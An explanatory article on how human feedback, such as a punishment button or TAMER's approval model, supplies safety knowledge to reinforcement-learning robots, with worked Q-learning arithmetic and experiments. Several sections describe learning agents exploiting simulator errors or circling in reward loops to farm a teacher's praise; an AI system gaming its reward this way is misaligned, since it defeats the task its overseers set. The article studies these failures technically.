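# Human Teachers and Simple Feedback as a Source of Safety Information for Robots that Learn by Reinforcement

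## Why a learning robot needs safety knowledge from a person

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error how to act. On a robot, the program tries movements, receives a number after each one, and increasingly chooses the movements that bring higher numbers. Nobody has to write out the solution in advance, but on a physical machine some of the trials break things. The program cannot predict that a movement will be harmful until it has tried that movement or something like it, whereas a person watching the robot can often foresee the accident. Since the early 1990s, researchers have looked for ways to give the program that person's knowledge, through means as simple as a button, a suggested direction or a joystick.

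### A robot beside a staircase

Suppose a small wheeled robot has to carry parcels across a landing with an open staircase along one side. The learning program that chooses its movements is the *agent*. At each moment the agent has a description of the situation, called the *state*, which here is where the robot stands and which way it faces. The agent picks an *action*, such as "forward", "left" or "right", and then receives a *reward*, a number the designer defines. The reward might be +1 for reaching the far end, −1 for going down the stairs and 0 for anything else. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time, and its rule for choosing an action in each state is its *policy*.

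To choose well, the agent estimates the *action value* Q(s, a), the total future reward it expects after taking action a in state s. If it always took the action with the highest estimated value, it would learn nothing about the others, so it also needs *exploration*, which means trying actions whose results it does not yet know. A common rule is to take a random action a small fraction of the time, perhaps one step in ten, and the action with the highest estimated value otherwise.

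Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is the classic way to learn action values. After the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in a new state s′, it adjusts one estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

The term in brackets is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, minus the value the agent expected. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new one.

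Suppose the robot is at the top step, the agent picks "forward", and the robot falls down the stairs. The reward is −1, the learning rate is 0.3, and the value of "forward" in that state started at 0. The fall ends the attempt, so there is no next action and the term with γ is zero.

- First fall: 0 + 0.3 × (−1 − 0) = −0.3
- Second fall: −0.3 + 0.3 × (−1 + 0.3) = −0.51
- Third fall: −0.51 + 0.3 × (−1 + 0.51) = −0.657

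The correct value is −1. After n falls the estimate is −(1 − 0.7ⁿ), so the robot has to fall seven times, and be repaired each time, before the estimate drops below −0.9.

If "left" and "right" still have values of 0, then −0.3 is already the lowest of the three, and an agent that always took the highest-valued action would stay off the stairs after one fall. But the agent also explores. If it takes one action in ten at random and has three to choose from, it will still pick "forward" about once in every thirty visits to the top step. In the simplest version of Q-learning, each state also has its own entry in a table, so a fall at one spot teaches the agent nothing about a spot ten centimetres away. Neural networks reduce the number of falls by generalizing between similar states, but they still need some falls to learn from. A learning rate of 1 would bring the value to −1 after a single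 fall, but the agent would still need that fall, and its estimates would jump about with every chance outcome.

García and Fernández (2015) conclude in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* that an agent in a high-risk setting cannot avoid every disaster without outside knowledge, because random exploration has to visit a bad state before it can label the state as bad. In *A Conceptual Framework for Externally-influenced Agents*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021) give the example of poisonous berries. A person can learn from the environment that the berries are poisonous, by eating them and falling ill, or can learn the same thing from a friend's warning without getting sick.

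### What simulators and penalties leave unsolved

A robot can have its accidents in a simulator, where falls do no damage. This works very well for some machines. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) cites four-legged robots that cross difficult terrain and drones that have beaten human champions at racing, all after learning in simulation. The paper also stresses that no simulator is perfect. Friction, flexing joints, a draining battery and human behaviour are all hard to model, and a policy can score well in simulation by exploiting the simulator's errors. Such a policy may endanger a real robot and anyone near it. The parcel robot, for instance, might learn to brake two centimetres from the top step because its simulated tyres never slip.

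In *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) ran the same five controllers on a low-cost tabletop arm and in a careful simulation of it. The controllers ranked in the same order in both, but each one's success rate was higher in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points. These results bear only indirectly on the safety of robots that learn by reinforcement, because none of the five controllers had learned that way and the benchmark measures completed tasks, not accidents.

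Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín (2025), in *SLAC*, ran a more direct test with a real two-armed mobile robot on four tasks of wiping a whiteboard and clearing a table. Policies that went straight from simulator to robot succeeded in 0 to 4 of 10 attempts, depending on the task. Each simulated scene had taken under 20 minutes to build, so a better simulator might have produced better results. During 50 minutes of learning on the real robot, an agent that learned from scratch committed 6 to 22 safety violations per task, while an agent that started with experience from the simulator committed 26 to 37. So the simulated practice, at least in this form, did not make the real practice safer.

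The team's own method, which needed no human teacher during learning, had the lowest counts in that experiment, at 0 to 4 per task. It first used the rough simulator to learn a set of safe movements, and the real robot then chose only among those. This is good evidence that a robot can get some safety knowledge from a simulator. The method worked for hazards that the designers had listed beforehand, mainly collisions and excessive force.

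The other obvious remedy is to write hazards into the reward, as with the −1 for the stairs. The first problem, as in the arithmetic above, is that the agent learns of the penalty only by incurring it. Hu and colleagues penalised collisions and large contact forces in all four of their tasks, and the violations still happened.

The size of the penalty is also hard to choose. *Trajectory First* (2025) explains that a robot learns unsafe behaviour if the collision penalty is too small and avoids all contact if it is too large. In a simulated button-pressing task, one existing algorithm given a deliberately excessive penalty learned policies that never touched the button.

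Even a well-sized penalty can teach a robot unsafe behaviour. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated arm to reach past two pillars that it could not sense. A penalty for collisions alone is zero whether the arm is one millimetre from a pillar or ten centimetres away. Because every step was also penalized, the arm learned a short path that cleared the pillars by 9.6 mm. When Hao increased the pillars' radius from 30 mm to 55 mm, the rate of safe successes fell below 10%. Raising the collision penalty 25 to 50 times produced a safety margin in only one or two runs out of ten. A penalty that grew as the arm approached a pillar worked better, giving a clearance of 47.9 mm and keeping safe successes above 88% at every pillar size. A hand-written reward can therefore work if its author has foreseen the hazard and knows where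 it is, but many hazards in a house or a workshop don't meet those conditions.

Some algorithms replace the fixed penalty with a limit on how often accidents may happen. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) tested one of them, constrained policy optimization, on a simulated four-legged robot. The limit was 0.05 falls per episode (one attempt at the task), but the rate settled at 0.96. The robot fell about 37,000 times during training, more than twice as often as with an ordinary algorithm that had no limit. The paper attributes this to such methods acting only after a violation has happened.

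### Safe while learning, safe afterwards

Those 37,000 falls happened during training and don't show how often the finished policy falls. If a teacher catches the parcel robot every time it reaches the top step, training is perfectly safe, but nobody yet knows what the robot will do without the teacher. A policy that fell thousands of times in simulation, on the other hand, may be very safe on the landing.

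*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists whether each algorithm has a mathematical guarantee that covers the training period, the policy after learning has settled, or both. Constrained policy optimization, the method that overran its limit, has neither guarantee. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) warns that policies from soft-limit methods like this one can still fail catastrophically once in use.

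Experiments with helpers need the same care, because otherwise the robot's score includes the helper's skill. Daneshmand and colleagues protect their simulated robots with a backup controller that takes over in risky states, so they also tested the final policies with the backup switched off. On a simulated four-legged body called Ant, their policy then fell 90 times on average, against 939 for the ordinary algorithm. On the more realistic Go1 robot, it earned less reward without the backup than with it, and they concede that it is not fully self-sufficient there. *GAINS* (2026), a study of human interventions, uses a stricter rule in its real-robot tests and counts any episode in which a person helped as a failure.

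### Two families of safe reinforcement learning

García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning as learning policies that maximise the expected return (the discounted sum of future rewards) in problems where it is important to perform reasonably, respect safety constraints, or both "during the learning and/or deployment processes". Because of the "and/or", a method qualifies even if it protects the robot only while it learns, or if it destroys robots during learning but eventually produces a careful policy.

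García and Fernández sorted the methods of the time into two families. The first changes what the agent optimises. Instead of maximising the average return, the agent may maximise the worst possible return, subtract a measure of risk, or respect a constraint. For example, a worst-case version of Q-learning never raises an estimate, and in the staircase example it would lower the value of "forward" from 0 to −1 after a single fall. That is a larger drop than the earlier one to −0.3, but the agent still has to fall once, and one test in the 2000s found the resulting agent so pessimistic that the caution did more harm than good. García and Fernández's main criticism is that with most of these methods, the agent keeps running into danger until it has learned to estimate the risk.

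The second family keeps the same goal and changes how the agent explores. Some of its methods use a measure of risk to guide exploration, but the agent again has to learn that measure first. The rest use outside knowledge as a starting point, as demonstrations from which to derive a policy, or as advice from a teacher during learning. The first two kinds of outside knowledge don't cover states that nobody prepared the robot for, but a teacher who is still present can respond when exploration leads to one.

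Teacher advice can therefore keep the agent far from catastrophic states from the earliest steps of learning, which García and Fernández see as its advantage. In the staircase example, the teacher can advise the robot while the value of "forward" is still 0. In some algorithms, the agent asks for help. In others, the teacher decides when to advise, and García and Fernández list two drawbacks of this approach. The teacher has no rule for choosing the best moment, only a feeling that is inconsistent from one occasion to the next. The teacher also has to watch constantly, which takes time and money.

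A decade later, both complaints still apply. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) gives operators of real robots a procedure. They do the whole task for the robot in the first three to five episodes, let it explore alone once it has strayed badly, and complete a full episode for it after five failures in a row. But the procedure is meant to speed up learning, while separate limits keep the robot safe, and the paper acknowledges that operators cannot follow the procedure strictly. Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, argue that fatigue, slow reactions and cost limit how long and how widely people can supervise training, and they try to remove the person from the loop. *UniIntervene++* (2026) instead hands routine corrections to a second learning program and keeps human takeover as a safety backstop.

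### The forms that human input takes

Bignold and colleagues classify outside help partly by whether it arrives before, during or after training. These categories are too coarse for a robot at the top of a staircase, because advice given during training may still come a second too late. Help also differs in how much behaviour it covers. According to *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a demonstration often spans a whole episode, while a correction concerns just a few steps.

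| Form of input | When it arrives | What it tells the agent about danger |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration: a person performs the task | Usually before the agent starts exploring | One way through that avoided harm, with little about what lies off that path |
| Evaluative feedback: a signal of approval or disapproval, such as a button press | After the action, or while it is under way | That recent behaviour was bad; this prevents harm only if the teacher reacts to an early warning sign |
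| Guidance: information that narrows or directs the choice | Before the action | Which actions to try; the dangerous ones stay untried, and the agent may never learn why |
| Block: the teacher stops a proposed action and substitutes a safe one | After the agent has chosen, before the robot moves | That this particular action is unacceptable in this state, without the accident |
| Takeover: the teacher controls the robot for a period | While the robot is moving, ideally before harm | That the robot was heading for trouble, and how a person got it out; which earlier action was at fault remains unclear |

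## Learning from a punishment button on a mobile robot

Quintía, Iglesias and colleagues (2013), in *Learning on Real Robots from Experience and Simple User feedback*, taught a wheeled robot to drive along a wall by giving a person one button to punish it with. The robot started with no knowledge of the task or the building, and nobody wrote a reward function. The system is a good place to start because its algorithm is small enough for a reader to follow how one button press changes the numbers, although the system is old and the task is easy by today's standards.

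### What the button does

A teacher holding a wireless joystick watches the robot. When the robot does something the teacher dislikes, the teacher presses a button that gives the agent a negative reward and takes control away from it. The teacher then drives the robot a short distance to a place where it seems safe to continue, and presses a second button to return control to the agent.

So one press combines evaluative feedback with a takeover, and the agent learns from the feedback but ignores everything the robot does under the joystick. If a teacher rescued the parcel robot from the top of the stairs, the agent would learn that it had done something wrong there, but it would have no record of how the teacher drove it to safety. Quintía and colleagues chose this design to show how fast the agent could learn from its own experience, and left learning from the teacher's driving for future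 work. Later systems for real robots get much of their training data from such takeovers.

If the teacher does not press the button in a control cycle, the reward is zero, so the agent cannot tell whether the teacher was satisfied or distracted. Quintía and colleagues also expected teachers to be inconsistent. The same person may punish an action in one spot and allow nearly the same action in another, or may change their mind during training about what is right.

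The group had first tried to train the robot without a person. Quintía, Iglesias and colleagues (2012), in *Learning in real robots from environment interaction*, used a written rule that punished the robot whenever it came too close to the wall or strayed too far from it. After a punishment, the robot backed up by itself until the punishments stopped. According to Quintía Vidal (2013), in *Robots capaces de aprender y adaptarse al entorno*, a doctoral thesis on the same project, the group gave this up because somebody had to rewrite the rule and the reversing program for each new task, and the reversing program did not always work well, which slowed learning. Iglesias, Rodríguez and colleagues, in *Learning on real robots from their direct interaction with the environment*, presented the joystick as usable by a person with no knowledge of robotics.

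### Predicting the time until the next punishment

An ordinary agent estimates the sum of its future rewards. This one estimates the *time before failure*, written Tbf, which is the number of seconds until the next punishment. It stores that estimate in the form

$$Q = E\big[-e^{-Tbf/50T}\big]$$

where T is the control period (the time between one command to the wheels and the next) and E means the average over what might happen. The value runs from −1, for a punishment right now, towards 0, for a punishment that is very far off. To read a stored value as a time, one turns the formula round:

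$$Tbf = -50\,T\,\ln(-Q)$$

In the experiments T was 0.3 seconds, so 50T is 15 seconds. A value of −0.8 then means −15 × ln(0.8), or about 3.3 seconds. The robot always drove at 15.24 cm/s, so it would cover 51 cm before the predicted punishment.

| Stored value Q | Predicted time to punishment | Distance driven by then |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 s | 0 cm |
| −0.98 | 0.3 s (one control period) | 5 cm |
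| −0.95 | 0.8 s | 12 cm |
| −0.8 | 3.3 s | 51 cm |
| −0.4 | 13.7 s | 2.1 m |
| −0.1 | 34.5 s | 5.3 m |

Each value starts as a random number between −1 and −0.95, so the agent at first predicts a punishment within 0.8 seconds whatever it does, and its first turns are random.

The mathematics is close to ordinary Q-learning. After a step without punishment, the value of a state should equal the value of the next state times a discount factor of e^(−1/50), or about 0.98. An agent that received −1 for each punishment and 0 otherwise, and that discounted by 2% per step, would learn the same values up to a constant factor. The advantage of the new form is that a person can check a prediction of 3.3 seconds with a stopwatch, while nobody can tell whether an action value of −0.8 is right. A large gap between the predicted and actual times shows that the learning has gone wrong. Quintía Vidal used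 these gaps in simulation. When the predicted time was much longer than the actual time, the agent was probably confusing two situations that needed different actions, so the program split them into separate states.

The new form did not always make learning much faster. *Simultaneous Learning of Perceptions and Actions in Autonomous Robots* (Quintía, Iglesias and colleagues, 2010) compared it with older algorithms, using a programmed reward and 15 training runs for each. The new form learned to follow a wall in 16 minutes 39 seconds on average, against 29:37 for Q-learning. A variant of Q-learning that passes each reward back over many earlier steps took 17:21, too small a difference to matter given standard deviations of about 8 minutes. On a harder task, driving through a doorway, Quintía Vidal reports a clearer lead over the same variant, 47 minutes against 97.

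The average in the formula has the useful side effect of making the predictions cautious. Suppose a turn leads to punishment after 1 second half the time and after 30 seconds the other half. The mean delay is 15.5 seconds, but the stored value converts back to 9.4 seconds because early punishments weigh more.

However, time before failure doesn't measure how bad the failure is. Brushing against a plant and falling down the stairs each count as one press of the button, so an agent that maximizes this time would choose a fall in 20 seconds over a scrape in 10. This objective also gives the robot no reason to get anywhere. Parking would be a perfect solution unless the teacher punished it. The experiments prevented parking by fixing the forward speed, so the agent chose only how sharply to turn. The robot could still drive in small circles, and only the teacher's use of the button discouraged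 this.

Researchers still work on predicting robot failures, usually with a separate program that monitors the policy. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) tries to flag, as early as possible, when a policy learned from demonstrations will not complete its task. It gives a yes-or-no prediction and does not estimate how many seconds remain before the failure.

### How the agent chooses a turn

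A single policy learned too slowly for a real robot, so the group moved to a collection of policies that vote. It had been publishing on such collections since 2009, and Rodríguez, Iglesias and colleagues described one in 2010 in *Parallel robot learning through an ensemble of predictors*. In the 2013 system, each policy proposes an interval of turning speeds for every state, for example 0 to 0.5 radians per second. The intervals are random and never change. The agent learns how much to trust each policy in each state, and stores this as a separate Q for every policy.

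To choose a turn, the agent gives each possible turning speed a score:

$$\text{score}(a)=\frac{1}{n_a}\sum_{l\ \text{proposing}\ a}\big(1+Q^l\big)$$

Here n_a is the number of policies whose interval contains the turning speed a, and Q^l is the value of policy l in the present state. The score is just the average trust in the policies that propose a. Suppose there are three of them:

- Policy A proposes −0.4 to 0.1 and has a Q of −0.9, so its weight is 0.1.
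- Policy B proposes 0 to 0.5 and has a Q of −0.4, so its weight is 0.6.
- Policy C proposes 0.3 to 0.8 and has a Q of −0.8, so its weight is 0.2.

Only policy B supports a turn of 0.2, which scores 0.6. A and B both support a turn of 0.05, which scores 0.35, and B and C both support a turn of 0.4, which scores 0.4. Support from a distrusted policy lowers a turn's score, so the agent will pick a turn between 0.1 and 0.3, which only the trusted policy, B, supports.

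The agent always takes the turn with the highest score and never tries one at random, so unlike the agent in the staircase example, it won't repeat a known mistake by chance. It explores after it fails, because a punishment lowers a turn's value to about the level of the untried turns, and one of those may then score highest.

Each policy has to identify the robot's state before it can vote. A reading from the robot's laser scanner and ultrasound sensors consists of 557 distances, and almost no reading occurs twice. Each policy therefore groups similar readings into states with its own Fuzzy ART network, a method from 1991. The network stores one typical pattern for each state. When a new reading arrives, the network finds the stored pattern that fits best and checks whether the match reaches a threshold, the *vigilance*. If it does, the network assigns the reading to that state; otherwise,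 it adds a new state.

If a robot has a single sensor that reads 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, the network can also record the complement, 0.4, so the input is (0.6, 0.4). The match between the input and a stored pattern is the sum of the smaller number in each position, divided by the sum of the input. If the best stored pattern is (0.5, 0.5), the match is (0.5 + 0.4) / (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.9. A policy with a vigilance of 0.86 would treat this as a familiar state, and one with a vigilance of 0.92 would create a new state. The group's first set of simulations in 2012 used vigilance values ranging from 0.86 to 0.92.

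Each policy gets its own nearly random vigilance, so the policies divide the world up differently and tend not to make the same mistakes. Fuzzy ART also keeps rare situations apart from common ones. A robot that follows walls spends most of its time parallel to a wall and very little facing a corner, but the corner still gets its own state. This is useful for safety because dangerous places are often ones the robot seldom visits. However, when a policy opens a new state, it has no information about it and proposes a random interval there. *Simultaneous learning of perception and action in mobile robots*, the 2010 journal article behind the algorithm, found that learning to see and to act at the same time did not increase learning time.

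### What a press changes

The agent keeps the last stretch of driving in memory. As long as no punishment comes, it updates the oldest moment in that memory, moving the stored value 5% of the way towards a new estimate based on what has happened since. When the teacher presses the button, the agent updates every moment in the memory at once, moving each value 95% of the way towards its new estimate. In both cases it changes only the policies that had proposed the turn the robot made.

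Suppose a policy predicted 3.3 seconds at the moment of the press, when the correct answer was 0.3 seconds, or one control period. The stored value goes from −0.8 to −0.971, which corresponds to 0.44 seconds. One press is enough here, whereas the robot in the staircase example, with a learning rate of 0.3, needed seven falls to get within a tenth of the right value. Predictions rise much more slowly than they fall. If the agent sees evidence that the same policy had 10 seconds left, one update raises the prediction only from 3.3 to 3.6 seconds. Quintía and colleagues justify the difference on the grounds that punishments are rare, so each one has to count for more. That seems right for a robot near a hazard, although it also means that a single mistaken press can cancel the effect of a lot of good experience.

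How far back does the blame go? For each earlier moment k, the agent mixes what it has just observed with what the voting policies had predicted at the time, written u:

$$Tbf_k = \lambda\,(Tbf_{k+1} + T) + (1-\lambda)\,u_k$$

After a punishment, λ is 0.15. Suppose the policies had been predicting 3.3 seconds all along. The last turn before the press gets an estimate of 0.3 seconds. The turn before it gets 0.15 × 0.6 + 0.85 × 3.3, or about 2.9 seconds, and the one before that gets about 3.3. Almost all the punishment therefore applies to the final 0.3 seconds, in which the robot travels less than 5 cm. If the teacher is 0.6 seconds late, the agent punishes the wrong turn and barely punishes the real mistake. Further punishments at the same spot would slowly lower the predictions for earlier turns, because the lowered predictions enter later updates through u.

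That value of λ may be wrong, though. Quintía Vidal writes that λ should normally be larger after a punishment than at other times, yet both the thesis and the article list 0.15 after a punishment and 0.99 otherwise. This may be a slip in the text, or somebody may have swapped the two numbers. With a λ of 0.99, the turn before last would drop to about 0.6 seconds and the one before it to just under 1 second, so a slightly late press would still punish the real mistake. The difference matters a lot for a human teacher, but the published results can't show which value was used.

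Late reactions are still a research problem. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026), which studies robots that imitate an expert, assumes that the expert steps in only when the total error within a time window exceeds what they will tolerate.

The last part of the algorithm adds new policies. They start in a second group that does not vote. Whenever the robot makes a turn that goes unpunished, each policy in this group widens its interval for that state to include the turn. After a certain number of mistakes, the oldest policy in the group starts voting. Its intervals are based on turns that worked, whereas the original voters had random ones. Quintía and colleagues present this as a way to remove unsuitable policies as well, but according to the thesis, the agent never deletes any, and poor policies stay in the collection with a low value and little influence.

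### Three experiments with a real robot

The robot was a Pioneer 3DX, a common wheeled research platform. It had a laser scanner that covered 270 degrees, a ring of 16 ultrasound sensors, and bumpers. The agent could choose among about 900 turning speeds, from 0.8 radians per second in one direction to 0.8 in the other. In all three experiments, the robot had to follow the wall on its right, and the agent learned from scratch each time.

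The first course was a small area fenced in with foam boards. The teacher punished the robot mostly during the first laps, and after six laps it drove round without mistakes.

The second experiment began in the entrance hall of a university department, which the team closed off from the rest of the building with boxes. The robot drove three laps and received punishments only on the first. The team then removed the boxes and let it drive through the whole department, which had corridors with benches and plants, others with printers and copying machines, and doorways. It needed few further punishments, most of them at the doorways. This is the most interesting of the three results because everything beyond the hall was new to the robot.

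In the third experiment the robot started in one of the corridors and was not confined. It made most of its mistakes on the first lap and almost none on the second. Quintía Vidal adds that the robot behaved badly when it first came out of the corridors into the hall. The hall looked so different that the policies created new states for it, and the robot had to learn what to do in each one.

These results show that one person with one button can teach a real robot to follow a wall within a few laps, from a random start, without a simulator or a written reward. This was worth showing in 2013 because most reinforcement learning for robots took place in simulation.

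The experiments don't show that the button made the robot safer, or by how much. The evidence is a set of maps of the robot's path, with circles around the areas where it was punished. The punishments aren't counted, and one circle may stand for several presses. Each experiment is reported as a single run with no comparison condition. To measure the button's effect, one would want to run the same agent on the same course with an automatic reward, and again with a teacher who drives the robot out of trouble but never punishes it. One would also want to count collisions separately from punishments, since a teacher may press the button merely because the robot has drifted too far from the wall. The robot had bumpers, so counting contacts would not have been hard.

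The number of punishments per lap also depends on the teacher, who may become more tolerant or may set the robot down past the difficult corner. The laps without any presses are better evidence because the robot drove them without help, although there were few of them and the agent was still learning.

The group's 2012 system, which used the written rule and the automatic reversing on the same type of robot, drove without mistakes from the fourth lap. Comparing this with the six laps with a human teacher doesn't show that the person slowed learning, because the course, the laser scanner and the algorithm also differed. In 2012 each policy could change its intervals and had a second score, U, which rose when the policy's proposals came just before a failure and reduced its vote. The 2013 system dropped U and kept the intervals fixed, partly to save memory and partly so that the agent could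 keep learning without waiting for a failure.

Unlike its successor, the 2012 version was tested repeatedly. Quintía and colleagues ran it 30 times in simulation, counting the task as learned once the robot had driven for ten minutes without a mistake. Learning took 14.6 minutes on average. They then rescaled the sensor readings so that nearby obstacles stood out more, and allowed a wider range of vigilance values, and the average fell to 6.6 minutes. An agent can only associate a punishment with a situation it can recognise, and these changes in how the agent perceived its surroundings more than halved the learning time while the teaching signal stayed the same.

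The thesis also shows that learned policies can fail in new places. Quintía Vidal trained 30 policies in simulation with the single-policy algorithm and a programmed reward, switched learning off, and tested them in an unfamiliar simulated corridor. With all 362 laser readings as input, 2 of the 30 got through without a mistake. With only the 22 most relevant readings, 12 did, and most of the others failed just once, at a tight turn unlike anything in their training. The 2013 voting system was intended to do better and may well do so, but nobody ran this test on it.

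The robot's low speed probably helped too. At 15 cm/s, the robot travels 15 cm if the teacher reacts a second late. At a walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, it would travel 1.4 metres in that time, and the teacher would often press the button too late to prevent an accident.

Quintía Vidal also let other people try the button at public science workshops, but acknowledges that this was not a thorough study. The participants were university-educated adults with no background in robotics. After a few simple instructions, most taught the robot to follow a wall within minutes, and those who understood how the learning worked did it faster. Some changed their minds about which wall the robot should follow. Some punished it before it had done anything clearly wrong, and others felt that it was ignoring them because it kept repeating a mistake. A few scolded the robot out loud and only remembered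 the button several control cycles later. According to the thesis, this delay could seriously harm the learning.

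## How a robot can interpret approval and disapproval

The robot in the previous section had a single button, and its program treated each press as the end of a countdown. Many systems also have a button for praise, and the designer has to decide what a press means. The program can treat it as reward to collect, as an opinion to predict, or as a sign that the robot is doing better or worse than usual.

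The decision matters for safety. Suppose a teacher used to praise the parcel robot with five quick presses whenever it stopped short of the stairs, but now gives only one because stopping has become routine. One of the algorithms below would make the robot more likely to stop next time, and another could make it less likely. The algorithms also differ in what they learn when the teacher gives no feedback.

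### Praise as reward to collect

The simplest method is to replace r in the Q-learning update with the teacher's signal, for example +1 for praise and −1 for punishment. In *Simultaneous Control and Human Feedback in the Training of a Robotic Agent*, Mathewson and Pilarski (2016) used a teacher's key presses as the reward for an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The algorithm controlled the elbow of a Nao, a small humanoid robot, which had to follow a moving target. Their preliminary results suggest that the human signal may help. However, this task has no end point, and the method runs into problems in tasks that have one.

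Suppose the parcel robot is one step from the far end of the landing. Finishing earns +5 and ends the attempt. The teacher also gives +1 for every step towards the end and nothing for a step back. The robot can finish, or it can step back, step forward for another +1, and repeat this forever. With discount factor γ, the repetition is worth

$$\gamma + \gamma^3 + \gamma^5 + \dots = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}$$

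If γ is 0.99, shuttling back and forth beside the stairs is worth about 50, ten times the value of finishing, so the robot never delivers the parcel. Punishing each step back with −0.5 still leaves the shuttling worth about 25. To stop this, the teacher would have to punish retreats about as hard as they praise advances. If γ is 0.9, shuttling is worth 4.7 even without punishment, slightly less than finishing.

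People readily create such loops. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to follow a path to a house without entering a garden. Each person watched 24 steps by different dogs and rated each step on a scale from an electric shock (−1) to treats (+1). The ratings of 36 people contained at least one loop with a net gain. On average, even a lap that went along the path, through the garden and back to the start earned +1.20, because the praise for the good steps outweighed the punishment for the bad ones. In the same way, a robot might earn a net reward for a loop that takes it to the edge of the stairs.

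Ho and colleagues conclude that people use rewards and punishments to communicate which behaviour is right, and don't design them as a sum for the learner to maximise. (Policy shaping, another method, treats each press as uncertain evidence about which action is correct.)

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone modelled the feedback of 19 people who had trained a simulated car to climb a hill, then had an ordinary algorithm maximise each model's output. With a discount factor of 1, all 19 agents got the worst possible score, and with 0.99, 18 did. The researchers watched five of the agents, and all five were going round in loops.

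Those 19 people had originally trained a short-sighted agent, so they had no chance to adapt their feedback to a more far-sighted one. In a second experiment, 42 people each trained an agent in a simulated maze with the discount factor already set. Success still fell as the discount factor rose, and 35 of the 42 sets of feedback contained a loop with a net positive reward. Part of the problem is that people are generous with praise. In earlier experiments, 45 of 46 teachers gave more praise than punishment, including eight whose Tetris programs could barely play.

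One remedy is to stop the task from ending, which Knox and Stone (2014) found reduces the problem and sometimes removes it. If the parcel robot starts a new crossing after every delivery, finishing no longer cuts off the praise. Crossing the landing then earns at least 1 per step, compared with 0.5 for shuttling. Another remedy is a punishment-only button like Quintía's, which leaves no praise to collect.

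Treating feedback as reward gives the agent some foresight. If the robot sometimes rolls towards the stairs too fast to stop, and every action after that leads to punishment, the update passes the low value back to the earlier step, even though the teacher never judged that step. But a hazard that has led to no punishment has a value of 0, like any other unfamiliar place.

An agent that keeps learning after the teacher leaves will also treat the silence as a series of zero rewards. If the value of "forward" at the top step had reached −0.9, three unpunished falls would bring it back up to −0.31 at the learning rate of 0.3 from the staircase example. To prevent this, the designer has to switch learning off or supply another reward.

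### Predicting what the teacher will approve of

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, avoided the loops by making the agent ignore the future. Their framework is called TAMER, for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". It assumes that a teacher has already thought about the consequences of an action before pressing the button, so a press is a complete verdict on what the robot just did. The agent learns a model Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the teacher's signal h for each action, and then picks the action with the highest prediction:

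$$a = \arg\max_a \hat{H}(s,a)$$

The agent learns the model by ordinary curve fitting, adjusting it after each press to reduce the error h − Ĥ. In the example above, the robot predicts +5 for finishing and 0 for stepping back, so it finishes. Like Quintía's robot, the agent needs no random exploration, because punishment is enough to make it try something else.

A press arrives late, so TAMER spreads it over several recent actions. The designer chooses a probability distribution for the teacher's delay, and each action gets a share equal to the probability that the teacher was reacting to it. A common choice is any delay from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, all equally likely. For a robot that picks a new action every 0.3 seconds, the shares are:

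- The latest action, which began 0.3 seconds before the press: 1/6
- The action before it: 1/2
- The one before that: 1/3

With the published settings, Quintía's algorithm attributes almost all of a person's disapproval to what the robot did in the last 0.3 seconds, whereas TAMER attributes most of it to what a person with normal reaction times was probably responding to.

In the first tests of TAMER, nine people trained programs to play Tetris, and by the third game the programs cleared about 66 lines per game. A comparable learning program without a teacher cleared 5 lines at that stage, and 50 after 120 games. The best programs without teachers eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but learned nothing in their first hundred games or more. On a robot, accidents would happen during this early stage of learning, which is when TAMER has its advantage. But Tetris has no accidents,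 so the experiment couldn't show that TAMER would reduce them.

Knox, Stone and Breazeal, in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, put TAMER on Nexi, a wheeled social robot. Nexi received the distance and direction of an object that the teacher could move, and chose between turning left, turning right, driving forward and staying still. Knox taught it five behaviours by pressing buttons on a presentation remote. These included driving up to the object, stopping at a conversational distance from it, and turning away from it. The first behaviour took 27 minutes of active training and the others took 5 to 10 minutes each, partly because Knox had more practice by then.

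TAMER worked on a real robot, Nexi, at least with one expert teacher and a driving speed of 7.5 cm/s. The paper doesn't report the number of collisions. The remote had a separate button for preventing them, which stopped the learning and made Nexi stay still.

The failed sessions are more instructive for safety. The University of Texas at Austin's *Videos of Nexi being trained with TAMER* show three failed attempts to train one behaviour before a successful one. According to Knox and colleagues, nearly all failures occurred because the teacher and the program had different information. When the object left the range of the tracking cameras, the program kept using its last known position, while Knox judged the robot by where the object really was. As a result, the agent attached sensible feedback to the wrong situation. An alarm that sounded when tracking was lost solved this. A teacher who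 punishes a robot for approaching stairs that its sensors don't register would have the same problem, but without an alarm to reveal it.

When Nexi's TAMER program met a situation the teacher had never judged, it looked up the most similar situations with feedback on the same action. The less similar a situation was, the more the program shrank its feedback towards zero. A punishment of −1 counted as only −0.5 at a distance equal to the full range of one sensor reading. Knox and colleagues did this so that a few harsh early punishments wouldn't make the robot abandon an action altogether. However, it also weakens the warning that earlier punishments provide in dangerous places the teacher hasn't judged. Praise weakens too, but an action with weak praise still ranks above one with no feedback. If the teacher has praised "forward" all along the landing and never judged the top step, the robot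 will drive down the stairs.

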